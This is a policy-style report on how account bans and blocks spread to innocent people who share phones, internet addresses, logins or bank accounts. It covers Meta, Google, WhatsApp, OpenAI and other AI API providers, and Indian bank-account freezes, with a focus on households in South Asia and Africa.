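By the same standard, the mother in Bihar would probably keep her account, because her letters to suppliers contain no passwords or fake bank notices. The protection is less reliable when relatives write about the same things. Two brothers who both ask about a land dispute with the same neighbour could look like one person, and both might lose their accounts if one of them makes a threat.

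Writing style might help to distinguish people who share a device, but Verma and colleagues did not test whether their software could tell a returning offender from the offender's sister. They reported near-perfect matching of Wikipedia accounts, using only pairs that belonged to people who behaved maliciously both before and after a ban. Verma also cautions that some people return after a mistaken ban with no bad intentions, and that relying entirely on automated tools can make it harder for newcomers to join.

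Skeadas and colleagues would require human review before a platform permanently bans an established account that a person runs. That review would help the mother if she had two years of letters in her account. It would do less for a cousin who opened his first account last week on a borrowed phone, since he has no history to show that he is a separate person. Users like him will be common in places where many people are only now coming online.

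### A link that runs one way

A ban doesn't have to spread equally in both directions. Google explained its approach in April 2026, after an anonymous Reddit user wrote that it had banned all five of a British family's accounts. The user said the cause was a 14-year-old's sexual exchange with Google's chatbot, Gemini, on a tablet the whole family had used. Android Authority's *Family claims teenager's X-rated Gemini Live encounter got whole household's Google accounts* (2026) repeated the claim before Google had replied.

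Google then said that a ban does not "stick" to a device and that other people who have logged in on it don't automatically lose their accounts, according to Android Authority's *Google questions family's X-rated Gemini account-ban story* (2026). A ban on a parent also affects the children's accounts, but a ban on a child doesn't affect the parent's. Google found no recent British cases in its logs that fitted the story, and said that parts of the story didn't match how Gemini Live handles a camera.

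If true, the story would illustrate the problem with linking almost perfectly, which is a good reason to be careful with it. Nobody has confirmed it, and Google's denial is specific. But the denial doesn't rule the story out, because a company that doesn't automatically ban everyone on a device might still do so after a review.

If Google applied its stated rule to the family in Bihar, and the parents managed their children's accounts, a ban on the son would affect only his account. If the father were banned for fraud, his son and daughter would lose their accounts too. This may be because a child's account needs an adult to supervise it, but it still penalises the children for their father's behaviour, which they are the least able in the household to do anything about.

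### Thousands of people behind one address

An internet address is usually much weaker evidence than a device. IPv4, the older kind of address, allows about 4.3 billion combinations, and the organisations that distribute them had run out of unallocated blocks by the early 2010s. Many operators responded with carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), which puts many customers behind one public address. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. Hundreds or even thousands of people can appear to a website as a single visitor.

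Engineers have known about the danger for years. In 2015 Ofcom, the British telecom regulator, warned that blocking one shared internet address as a source of spam could affect an operator's entire subscriber base. Until recently, though, researchers had done little to measure how websites treat these addresses.

Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied this at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. They wanted software that could recognise a CGNAT address from its outgoing traffic. Web requests don't show whether they came through CGNAT, so they first had to collect addresses whose status they already knew.

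The researchers used more than 9,000 small measuring devices on networks around the world. Each device traced the route from itself to its own public address. If the route included an address from a range reserved for operators' internal use, the device was probably behind CGNAT. The researchers also searched public records for labels such as "cgnat" in the names that operators give their addresses, and checked customer and market reports to confirm that those operators used CGNAT. For comparison, they collected addresses belonging to VPNs and proxies, which many people choose to route their traffic through.

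This gave them over 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 ordinary single-subscriber addresses. They trained the software on 70% of the addresses and tested it on the rest. They kept each block of neighbouring addresses in one group, so the software couldn't succeed simply by memorising blocks.

The software analyzed a 1% sample of web requests over 24 hours. It measured how varied the visitors' devices and settings were, how their connections behaved, and how many different sites they visited. Variety mattered more than volume because a single machine can send a huge number of requests, but they tend to be similar, whereas a thousand people sharing one address have different phones and visit unrelated sites.

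The software classified 98% of the test addresses correctly. Always guessing "ordinary" would have been right about 70% of the time, because that was the share of ordinary addresses in the labelled data. Most of the errors were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as CGNAT. The software may do worse in everyday use, because Giotsas and Fayed could only test it on addresses whose operators had left some public clue.

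They then compared bot traffic from CGNAT addresses and other addresses. Cloudflare scores every request on how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program). At the median CGNAT address, 4.8% of requests counted as bot traffic, compared with 4.7% at the median other address. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% against 13.1%, because some of the other addresses send almost nothing but automated traffic. Cloudflare's bot detection therefore showed no bias against people on shared addresses.

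The result was different for the rules that websites using Cloudflare set themselves. These sites applied rate limits to CGNAT addresses three times as often as to others. A rate limit restricts how many requests an address can make within a given time. For example, a site might allow each address 100 requests a minute, while a person browsing normally makes five. Fifty people sharing one address would then make 250 requests, and the site would reject 150 of them even though everyone is browsing normally.

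A rate limit is milder than a ban, because it often lasts only a few minutes and the user keeps the account and everything in it. Giotsas and Fayed also didn't study chatbots. An AI company whose users log in can count requests by account, so it has less need to count them by address. The study is good evidence that address-based rules penalise people who share addresses, but it doesn't show that AI companies are three times as likely to ban them.

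People in Africa are particularly exposed. CGNAT addresses make up a large share of all addresses in much of the continent, as in Central and Southeast Asia. Each African CGNAT address also carries many more distinct combinations of browser and device than a CGNAT address elsewhere, so more people probably share each one. The evidence for South Asia is less direct, but large parts of it, like large parts of Africa, have some of the world's highest numbers of internet users per available address.

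The imbalance exists partly because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest address blocks decades ago. Shortage doesn't fully explain the adoption of CGNAT, since many networks with more addresses than users have also adopted it.

Suppose 1,000 people share an internet address and one in ten uses a particular chatbot. If the company banned one of those users and extended the ban to every account linked by that address, 99 other people would lose access. A serious AI company seems unlikely to ban people for a shared address alone. A more realistic danger is that it treats a matching address as confirmation of a link it already suspects.

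Two customers who sign in on the print shop's phone share a device, and they may well share an internet address too, because the phone was probably using the same connection both times. A rule that requires two matching identifiers would then wrongly treat them as one person. The matching address adds no evidence that they are the same person, since anyone who uses that phone also uses its address.

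Shared internet addresses are an easier problem to fix than shared family phones. Cloudflare's software can distinguish the traffic of an address with a thousand users from that of an address with one. A company that knows an address is shared can give it little or no weight when linking accounts. On a phone, no comparable signal distinguishes a family of four from one person with four accounts.

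### WhatsApp's bans in India

Social platforms have been banning accounts on a large scale for much longer than AI companies have, and Indian law requires them to publish some of the results. WhatsApp has reported regularly on its Indian bans since 2021. It identifies each account by a phone number, so if a family relies on one number, a ban affects the whole family.

WhatsApp banned 4,429,500 Indian accounts in October 2026, about 1.05 million of them before any user had complained, according to Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026). The monthly total has been falling. It was 5,470,958 in April, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* (2026), and over 9.8 million in June 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Bans Over 98 Lakh Accounts In India In June*.

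In October WhatsApp also received 15,328 appeals against bans through its official complaints channels, or one for every 289 bans. Nearly everyone may have accepted the decision, or most of the accounts may have belonged to spammers with no interest in appealing. BOOM's *WhatsApp Banned 2 Million Indian Accounts In October* reported that in 2021 WhatsApp attributed more than 95% of its bans to automated or bulk messaging. If that is still roughly true, only a small share of the 4.4 million bans affected ordinary users.

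Even so, the remaining 5% would be about 220,000 accounts in one month. Appeals through the complaints channels may also be a small share of all appeals, because users can ask for a review in the app.

WhatsApp acted on 571 of the 34,306 complaints it received in October. NDTV Gadgets 360 explained in a report on earlier figures that "acting" can mean banning or restoring an account. WhatsApp therefore restored at most 3.7% of the accounts whose users appealed through these channels, which would be the rate if all 571 actions were successful appeals. A government appeals committee sent WhatsApp another 55 orders, and it complied with all of them.

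The share of complaints that led to action has also fallen, from 4.2% in June 2025 to 1.7% in October 2026. More than half of the October complaints were in the "other support" category, and many of those may have had nothing to do with bans, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that WhatsApp has become less willing to admit mistakes.

None of these figures shows how many bans resulted from a link to another account. There is some evidence that WhatsApp looks at devices as well as messages. On 3 August 2026 it blocked a number of users, including some in India, and placed their accounts under review for 24 hours. They saw a notice that WhatsApp was checking their "account activity and device info", according to The Pioneer's *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'* (2026).

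The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts 'put under review'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told the press, "Sometimes we get this wrong". WhatsApp did not say what had gone wrong that day, and there is no particular reason to think that shared phones caused it. But a day without WhatsApp is a substantial penalty for small firms in which several employees answer customers from one account, and such firms were common in the CUTS survey.

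### How Meta's mistaken bans spread

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, banned many people in 2025 who appear to have done nothing wrong. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes tens of thousands of complaints from around the world, often from people whom Meta had accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook groups and denied a wider one, but it reversed many of the bans the BBC asked about.

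Some of the bans spread from one service to another. A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. A human moderator reviewed and upheld the decision, but in late July Instagram restored the account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Meta banned him from Instagram again and, for the first time, from Facebook. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account.

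Arise News reported that a man in Aberdeen lost access to Instagram, Facebook and Messenger after a similar accusation. In March, PiunikaWeb (2026) described dozens of people who had lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts at the same time. Most of the early reports came from the Philippines. The reports were Reddit posts, and nobody seems to have checked whether the bans were mistaken.

In all these cases, Meta correctly linked accounts that belonged to one person. But at least in Ryan's case, the original accusation was wrong, and linking made the mistake more harmful because the false accusation spread to another service with each link.

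In at least one reported case, a ban affected a second person. ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025) describes a nurse in California, Natalia, whom Meta accused of breaking its child exploitation rules in July 2025. She denied it. Her boyfriend, Gavino Cervantes, then lost his building business's Instagram account because it was connected to her email address. About five customers had contacted him that day.

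This is much like the Bihar example, with an email address in place of a phone. Couples often help each other set up accounts, and a shared contact address shows only that they know each other. Meta had not responded when ABC7 published the story, so the explanation for the second ban may have come from the couple. One case also can't show how often this happens.

Before its 2026 ruling, the Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the ban was a mistake. Some had opened a new account to pay for customer support, and Meta had closed that too, because banned users may not open new accounts. Others said that strangers had broken into their accounts and used them before the ban. These commenters aren't a random sample, but their complaints show how a rule against returning offenders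 can punish people who weren't offenders to begin with.

The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani advocacy group, argues in its submission *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026) that abusers repeatedly return on new accounts, while Meta wrongly and often permanently bans journalists and human rights defenders, especially in remote or underrepresented regions. The group works with people who have had these problems, so it is well placed to notice them, but it gives no figures.

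The Board asked platforms to publish how many accounts they ban under each rule, broken down by region and language. That would help, but the Board did not ask for a separate count of accounts closed because of a link to another account. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether cases like Cervantes's are rare accidents or a regular result of the policy.

### When one login opens everything

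When many services depend on one login, a ban can cut off all of them without any link between accounts. In one well-known case, a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. His phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's storage. Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse material, and two days later Google closed his account. Newser dates the closure to February 2021, though people sometimes date it to 2022, when the New York Times reported it.

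Google shut down everything under Mark's name, including his mobile phone service, according to PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid*. The police investigated and cleared him. The investigator tried to contact him but couldn't, because his phone number and email address no longer worked, according to a New York Times passage on Slashdot. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

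A father in Texas had almost the same experience at almost the same time. Kashmir Hill, who reported on both cases, later said that neither man got his account back, according to an update in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*.

Mark's case shows how much people can lose when one company provides their email, photos and phone line, although it doesn't involve sharing, since he used his account himself. If a wife and children also depended on that phone line, they would lose it too, along with access to any accounts at other companies that send login codes to the number.

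A later case did involve a shared device. The New York Times reported in 2023, in a story the NZ Herald republished, that Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, had let her seven-year-old twins use a tablet logged in to her Google account. One of them filmed his bottom for a dare and uploaded the video to YouTube. Google's software flagged it within minutes, an employee confirmed the violation, and Watkins lost her email, photos and documents. She could no longer see her work schedule or bank statements.

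She appealed and explained that her sons had uploaded the video. Google's staff replied that it still broke the rules, even if a child had made it innocently. Google rejected her repeated appeals for more than a month. It restored the account a day after a reporter asked about it, and acknowledged that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

Dave Willner, who worked on safety at several large technology companies, told the Times that paedophiles also collect pictures that parents took innocently. Google might therefore be right to remove and report the video, whoever uploaded it. Closing the mother's email account is harder to defend on those grounds, because it does nothing more to stop the video from circulating.

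Watkins concluded that children should have their own accounts, which is also Google's advice. Under the rule Google described in 2026, a separate account for the twins would probably have protected Watkins's, because a child's ban doesn't apply to the parent or the tablet. Separate accounts give much less protection when a company links accounts by device. If the company bans everyone who has used the same phone as an offender, a family with four separate accounts can lose all four.

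## Blocking users of apps built on another company's model

Many people use an AI model without an account with the company that built it. A clinic, charity or farm adviser connects its own chatbot to the model, and people message the chatbot in an app or on WhatsApp. For example, FarmerChat, a farming assistant from the non-profit Digital Green, uses OpenAI's models. It has more than a million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future*.

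Specialised services like these have probably become a more important route to AI on WhatsApp since January 2026, when the app restricted other companies' general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI then withdrew its assistant from WhatsApp, according to an updated version of *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal et al., 2025).

The provider normally sees only the organisation that runs the chatbot. If someone on a pregnancy helpline asks how to make a nerve agent, OpenAI receives the request under the helpline's name, along with those of its other users. OpenAI has no login, phone number or device for that person, so its only sure way to stop them is to cut off the helpline's access.

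### OpenAI's warnings and blocks

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, software sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests are repeatedly rated high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. An earlier version of the page, from June 2026, applied the process to GPT-5 and all later models.

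The organisation therefore has about a week to find and stop the person responsible. A charity that logs which number sent each message could probably do this in an afternoon. A charity without those logs may have to either close its chatbot or hope that the requests stop.

A safety identifier makes the search easier and can narrow the penalty. It is a code that an app sends with each request so the model's provider can tell the app's users apart. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, developers should make the code by hashing a username or email address. Hashing uses a formula that always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse. For users who haven't logged in, developers can send a session ID, which identifies one visit. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, so a small charity may well not have set them up.

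With an identifier, OpenAI can act against a single user. Its mildest measure is to hold back an answer while it runs extra checks. The user gets the answer only if the request passes. A notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI thinks the user broke a rule, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. On WhatsApp, the user would probably notice only a slow reply.

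If OpenAI is highly confident that a user broke its rules, it blocks the identifier, and every later request with that identifier gets an error. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier." It used the same wording in June 2026 and had not changed it by late November, so the limit still appears to hold.

It doesn't seem to apply to every kind of block, though. OpenAI runs separate checks for hacking on its most capable cybersecurity models, and its *Cybersecurity checks* describes the resulting restrictions as temporary. Customers can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. If an organisation sends identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may restrict the whole organisation. OpenAI can evidently restore one user's access under these rules, but it doesn't explain why it can't under the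 others.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also lets organisations send a hashed code for each user. According to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, this is optional and helps the company "more precisely pinpoint violations". Anthropic advises organisations to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules, but it doesn't promise to limit its own penalties to those users.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* is more reassuring. Vercel passes developers' requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it tells developers that including an identifier makes a provider's penalty apply to one user instead of all the developer's traffic. But Anthropic sets its own penalties, and its warnings depend on violations across a customer's whole account, so identifiers may be more useful for finding an offender than for protecting the customer's other users.

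Google's *Abuse monitoring*, its published process for Gemini models, describes action against the developer's project or account but has no step for individual users of an app. Google may email the developer, limit or suspend access, and, for serious violations, permanently close access to Gemini and other Google services. For a charity that also keeps its email and files with Google, permanent closure could be much worse than losing a chatbot. Google says it will provide a link for appeals.

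In May 2026, a developer posting as sanjay_kinta (2026) complained in *Production Outage (5,000+ Users Impacted)* that Google had suspended the project behind a financial app, affecting all of the app's 5,000+ users. The cause was apparently an insecurely configured access key rather than anything a user had typed, so the case isn't evidence about misuse detection, but it illustrates how many people one suspension can affect.

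### Sharing a health or farming chatbot

OpenAI forbids people to share a ChatGPT account, but a health service may welcome several relatives writing from one number. Anand's *How a Chatbot Builds Women's Agency* describes how the Indian non-profit ARMMAN developed a pregnancy chatbot. One pregnant woman's mother told the team that she would ask questions too, because she wanted to know what to feed her daughter. Pregnant women in India often stay with their own mothers, so a good pregnancy chatbot will probably attract more than one user per phone.

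The clearest figure on sharing comes from a maternal-health phone pilot in Punjab, India. In *Access to and Use of Mobile Phone by Postpartum, Married Women*, 53 of the 102 women surveyed (52%) said they had to share their phone, typically with a sister-in-law or mother-in-law. Of the 75 who owned a phone, 76% used WhatsApp. The survey was small, didn't concern an AI chatbot and doesn't show how many people used each phone, but it covered the kind of women an AI maternal-health line would serve.

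Disha Didi is a WhatsApp chatbot that answers adolescent girls' questions about periods, contraception and pregnancy in four Indian states. IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap* quotes a resident of one district in West Bengal as saying "Many households only have one phone." The resident added that a father might ask why his daughter had looked for such things. A block could make this problem worse if the father read the chat to find out what caused it.

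For *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues built a menstrual-health chatbot with college women in Lahore, Pakistan, taking shared phones and watchful relatives into account. Only 13 women used it in the two-week trial, too few to show how common phone sharing is.

Farming services have better data on shared advice than on shared phones. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) covers 450 FarmerChat users in Kenya, whose median household had five members. In the previous 30 days, 79% had passed the chatbot's advice on to someone else, and 35% of those had told more than ten people. Blocking one farmer would therefore also affect people who had never used the phone, though they would lose only second-hand advice from a neighbour.

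Blocking a professional's number can affect even more people. ARMMAN has a second chatbot for the nurse-midwives who are many rural women's first contact with the health system. They use it to check, for example, when high blood pressure in pregnancy becomes dangerous. If a provider blocked a nurse's number because of what her son typed when he borrowed her phone, her patients would lose the benefit of the chatbot too.

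### One offender among 50,000 people

Suppose a charity runs a maternal-health line with 20,000 registered numbers, each used by an average of 2.5 people, or 50,000 people in total. One of them, a man using his sister's phone, asks for detailed help with growing and spreading a dangerous bacterium. The effect of a block depends on which identifying code, if any, the charity sends with each message.

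| What the charity sends | Who loses access | Can OpenAI recognise him if he returns? |
|---|---|---|
| No identifier | All 50,000 people | No, it sees only the charity |
| Hashed phone number | Everyone on that number, 2.5 people on average | Yes, on the same number, but it can't tell him from his sister |
| Session code | Whoever uses that session, often just him | No, his next session looks like a new user |

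The first row describes the worst case. One message would probably lead to a warning at most, and the charity would lose access only if similar requests continued. It might then be able to switch to another provider within days. It could also keep sending reminders and weekly pregnancy advice, which don't need a model.

If the charity sends a hashed number as an identifier, the penalty affects far fewer people but can come sooner. OpenAI can block an identifier after a single violation if it is confident enough, and it can't reverse the block. If the young man sends one such message and never tries again, his sister could be worse off than if the charity had sent no identifier. The identifier is clearly better for the other users, because they are much less likely to lose the service because of his behaviour.

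The average of 2.5 also understates the number of people a typical block affects, because a phone number with more users is more likely to have an offender among them. If half the numbers have one user and half have four, the average is 2.5, but 80% of the people are on four-user numbers. If everyone is equally likely to offend, a block removes 3.4 people on average (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4), of whom 2.4 did nothing wrong.

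Hashing a phone number also protects privacy less than it appears to. Indian mobile numbers have ten digits and start with 6, 7, 8 or 9, so there are only four billion possibilities, and a computer could hash them all to find a match. The charity can prevent this by adding a secret key to the formula. OpenAI could still recognise the number on the charity's line, but not if the young man used it with another organisation's chatbot.

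Session codes let the sister use the line again as soon as a new session starts, but they also let her brother back in. WhatsApp chats have no logout, so the charity has to decide when a session ends, perhaps after a day of silence. If the brother returns every week and breaks the rules each time, he looks to OpenAI like several unrelated users who each broke them once. Those violations still count against the charity, which brings back the risk to all 50,000 people.

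The charity can reduce that risk by keeping its own record of which number each session came from and suspending repeat offenders itself. When OpenAI blocks an identifier, it similarly asks organisations to stop the blocked user from opening new accounts.

OpenAI can't unblock a code, but the charity makes the codes, so it could also give the sister's number a new one. Her brother would get the new code too, and if he offended again, OpenAI might conclude that the charity was helping a banned user return. The case for a new code is stronger when a phone operator has reassigned the number to a stranger, who would otherwise inherit a permanent block.

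The charity may also struggle to tell the right person about a block. WhatsApp lets an organisation write freely to someone only within 24 hours of that person's last message. After that, the organisation must use a template that Meta has approved. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues, 2026) analysed 98,607 messages from a Nigerian maternal-health chatbot to 3,696 mothers. None of the 35,500 free-form messages sent inside the 24-hour window failed, but 98.6% of those known to be outside it did.

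If OpenAI blocks the young man immediately, the charity can explain why right away, but he is holding the phone and can delete the explanation. His sister may find out only when she next has a question. On the Nigerian line, the median gap between conversations was 51 days. An approved template sent later would be more likely to reach her, though she still might not be the one who reads it.

### False alarms

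OpenAI currently says it uses these identifier blocks in response to risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so questions about iron tablets, swollen feet or a baby's fever should rarely trigger one. That description also would not cover the fraudulent bank messages written by the son in Bihar, though OpenAI could still act against the organisation under its general rules.

Farming questions come somewhat closer to dangerous topics, because farmers ask about poisons and animal diseases. 60 Decibels found that among Kenyan farmers who had acted on their last FarmerChat query, 23% had done something about pest control and 14% had used veterinary services. A question about storing a pesticide is harmless, but it shares some vocabulary with a question about making a chemical weapon. FarmerChat may be outside the process for now, because the one model Digital Green names, GPT-4o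 Mini, is older than GPT-5.

OpenAI doesn't give an error rate for its biology and chemistry blocks, but it acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks, which it is still adjusting, may occasionally flag legitimate work. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Alvarez (2025) complained that Microsoft's version of the OpenAI service had temporarily blocked a whole platform. Alvarez was confident that nobody had broken the rules but mentioned that medical students might have uploaded study material with explicit medical terms. This is one customer's account and the cause is unconfirmed, but such uploads could plausibly get an educational service blocked.

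Even a very low error rate would affect some families on a large service. In the logs that Adepoju and colleagues analysed, the Nigerian mothers sent about eight messages each. At that rate, the invented line's 20,000 numbers would produce about 160,000 messages. If one harmless message in 100,000 led to a block, one or two numbers, used by about four people in total, would lose access. Such rare mistakes would probably never add up to a penalty for the charity if OpenAI received no identifiers, but with hashed numbers each mistake would block a family, and OpenAI would have no way to restore their access.

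## Frozen bank accounts and mobile-money blacklists

Police and banks began blocking accounts over money that passed through them long before AI companies began banning users. Many of the people affected have gone to court, and their cases provide better evidence of how such penalties go wrong. Losing a bank account is also a harsher penalty than an AI ban, because it may leave a family unable to buy food.

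### How a fraud complaint reaches a shopkeeper

In India, a fraud victim can call a national helpline or complain online. If a police officer decides that the complaint looks like a genuine financial cybercrime, the officer enters it on a platform that connects police forces with banks. The bank that received the money holds whatever is left of it, up to the amount the victim reported. If the money has moved on, the bank records where it went, and the next bank does the same. Investigators call each step a layer and continue until they have found all the money or it has left the banking system, for example as cash.

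Account freezes have to be quick, because a thief can empty an account in minutes. Between April 2021 and November 2025, victims reported losing about 530 billion rupees, and the platform stopped about 76 billion, or 14%, from reaching criminals.

Suppose a thief steals 100,000 rupees and divides it equally among ten accounts, each of which pays 1,000 rupees to ten people. The third layer then has 100 accounts. One belongs to the father in Bihar, whose wife uses it to take payments for her tailoring, and the 1,000 rupees it received paid for a blouse. If the banks hold only the disputed sum in each account, they block 100,000 rupees, the amount stolen. If they freeze the accounts completely and each contains 50,000 rupees, they block 5 million rupees, or 50 times the amount stolen.

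Real thieves also split money this way, sending small amounts to hundreds of accounts to evade the police (Patrika, 2026). The later layers probably contain a higher proportion of innocent people, because thieves eventually spend the money on ordinary things.

India's Supreme Court held in 1999 that police can freeze the bank account of an accused person "or any of his relations" if the account has direct links with the offence. Being related isn't enough, but families often send each other money, and a fraudster who sends his mother 5,000 rupees for groceries may create such a link.

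### Accounts frozen over tiny sums

The Allahabad High Court's *Ashish Rawat Versus Union Of India* (2026), a judgment on eleven petitions, quotes that ruling and describes several people who had received small amounts. Bank of Baroda blocked one man's account over two transfers, of 60 rupees and 1 rupee. A schoolteacher had been unable to use his salary account since November 2024 because of one credit of 10,000 rupees from Bengaluru, and could not make his home loan payments from it. These are the petitioners' own versions, and an accomplice would also deny knowing about the money.

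A complete freeze is hard to justify when the disputed amount is small. *MP High Court Issues Guidelines Against Mechanical Freezing Of Entire Bank Accounts* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that a bank froze accounts containing 25 million rupees over a suspected 980 rupees. *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing* (Thyagarajan) reports that the disputed sum was below 100 rupees in some Rajasthan cases.

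A freeze can also spread to a person's other accounts. *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts* (Upadhyay, 2026) describes a building-materials trader who received 36,000 disputed rupees in one account and then lost access to his accounts at other banks too. The penalty grew because the accounts were linked to one person, as it does when Meta's bans spread between services.

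Account freezes also affect large companies. In the Delhi High Court's *Malabar Gold and Diamond Limited versus Union of India* (2026), a jeweller had sold about 142 million rupees' worth of gold to a customer whom others later accused of fraud. Banks put roughly 8 million rupees of the jeweller's money on hold, although nobody had complained about the jeweller. The court ruled that a customer's offences don't by themselves justify freezing the seller's accounts.

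Some cases begin with an ordinary commercial dispute. In one, banks froze accounts after a complaint about a 20,000-rupee payment for visa services, and the Delhi High Court (2026) held that an indefinite freeze without an inquiry was unlawful. *Kerala High Court Allows Cybercrime Victim To Use Bank Account Frozen* (Jennath, 2026) describes how even a cybercrime victim had to go to court to use and close her own account, on which the authorities had placed a claim for 11.6 million rupees.

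### When sharing is part of the crime

The police have good reason to doubt an account holder who denies all knowledge of the money, because the account may be a mule account, which its holder has sold, rented or lent to someone moving stolen money. If the holder did so knowingly, sharing the account is part of the offence.

Some suppliers of mule accounts may work inside the banks. *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (TaxGuru, 2026) reports that police in one case arrested eight bank employees for allegedly sourcing such accounts.

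By 30 June 2026, India's Home Ministry had shared details of 3.2 million suspected first-layer mule accounts with banks and other institutions, NDTV reported. News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026) put the total at just over 2.7 million, apparently as of the end of January, so the ministry was adding at most about 100,000 accounts a month. Institutions had used the registry to decline transactions worth 257 billion rupees, according to Free Press Journal.

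These are numbers of flagged accounts, not frozen ones. They cover only the first layer, the accounts that receive money directly from victims, so they would exclude most shopkeepers and relatives who receive the money later. Many innocent people could therefore have frozen accounts even if the registry is very accurate.

A mule and an ordinary co-user can look similar at first. A student who rents his account to a stranger and a woman whose husband deposits his wages in hers have both let someone else use an account. But the transactions usually differ. A household account is used to pay for electricity and school fees, while a mule account may receive money from unrelated people and be emptied within the hour.

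The distinction is less clear if a son receives stolen money in the account his mother uses for her shop. Investigators following the Home Ministry's current procedure consider whether somebody operated a reported account without its holder's knowledge or consent. That could help the mother, but she may find it hard to prove that she didn't know. If she gave her son her bank card and PIN, the police might also take that as a sign she was involved.

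### How much the police can block

Indian courts broadly agree that a small disputed transfer doesn't justify freezing an entire account indefinitely, but they disagree about who can order a freeze. Section 106 of India's criminal procedure code lets police seize suspicious property and report the seizure to a magistrate afterwards. Section 107, which covers the attachment of criminal proceeds, requires a court order.

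| High Court ruling | Can police block money without a court order? | How much of the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi, January 2026 | No, they can seize property only as evidence | Only what a magistrate attaches |
| Allahabad, April 2026 | Yes, if they report it to a magistrate immediately | The suspect sum |
| Rajasthan, August 2026 | Yes, for a seizure that they report immediately | Normally the disputed sum, but all of it if the officer records specific reasons |

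The Delhi court followed earlier rulings in Kerala and Bombay. The Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the Kerala ruling but did not endorse it, so a person's protection may still depend partly on which state's court hears the case.

The Rajasthan ruling is probably the most practical of the three. Prasad (2026) explains in *Rajasthan High Court Issues Guidelines To Combat Blanket Freezing Of Bank Accounts* that the judge, who was dealing with 105 petitions, set general rules. Investigators must record a connection between the account and the offence, review the freeze periodically, and lift it if they find that the holder was not involved. They can freeze a whole account if, for example, it shows signs of being a mule account or they can't separate the stolen money from the rest.

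Courts have also criticised banks for going further than the police asked. The Kerala High Court (2026) has repeatedly limited holds to the amount the police named, unless the bank itself suspects mule activity. *Bank Can't Metamorphose Into Investigating Agency* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that in May the Allahabad court ordered a bank to pay 50,000 rupees for freezing a firm's account on suspicion, with no complaint or official order.

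A bank cannot hold only the disputed sum if nobody specifies the amount. In another case, the Kerala High Court (2026) found that the police had not specified an amount in their request, and considered it unjust to stop the account holder from using his account at all.

### The 2026 procedure for getting money back

The Home Ministry issued a national procedure on 2 January 2026. By default, banks hold only the reported amount. If an account attracts several complaints, the bank also suspends its digital services but still allows transactions at a branch. Police can order a full seizure only in connection with a registered criminal case.

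An account holder who objects to a hold starts at the bank. If the bank finds the explanation convincing, it has seven days to send the complaint to the police, who have 15 days to decide. A district officer can then review the decision within another 15 days, and the police have two days to act on the result. The whole process can take up to 39 days, plus any time the account holder takes to request the review. For a seizure or suspension, the account holder can also appeal to a state officer.

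If no official orders the hold to continue within 90 days of the bank submitting the complaint, the bank should normally lift it at the account holder's request. Police can ask for up to 90 more days, so even a hold on a modest sum may last half a year.

Under the procedure, someone other than the account holder can complain only if the holder is elderly, disabled or terminally ill and can't get to a branch. A woman who uses her husband's account while he works in another city can't complain on his behalf, even if most of the money in it is hers.

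It's also unclear how closely banks and police follow the new rules. LiveLaw's *Problem With CFCFRMS* points out that the procedure lacks the force of a statute, and that banks have not usually refused police requests that fail to comply with a ministry circular. A bank that ignores the police risks letting stolen money escape, while a bank that freezes too much may face only a lawsuit, which most customers can't afford to bring.

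Distance makes a wrongful freeze harder to undo. I4C's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for Financial Institutions to LEA* (2024) requires the agency that ordered a freeze to order its release, so a teacher in Uttar Pradesh may need a police station in Karnataka to unfreeze an account. The 2026 procedure encourages video calls. The Rajasthan court told local police and banks to contact the other state instead of making the customer travel.

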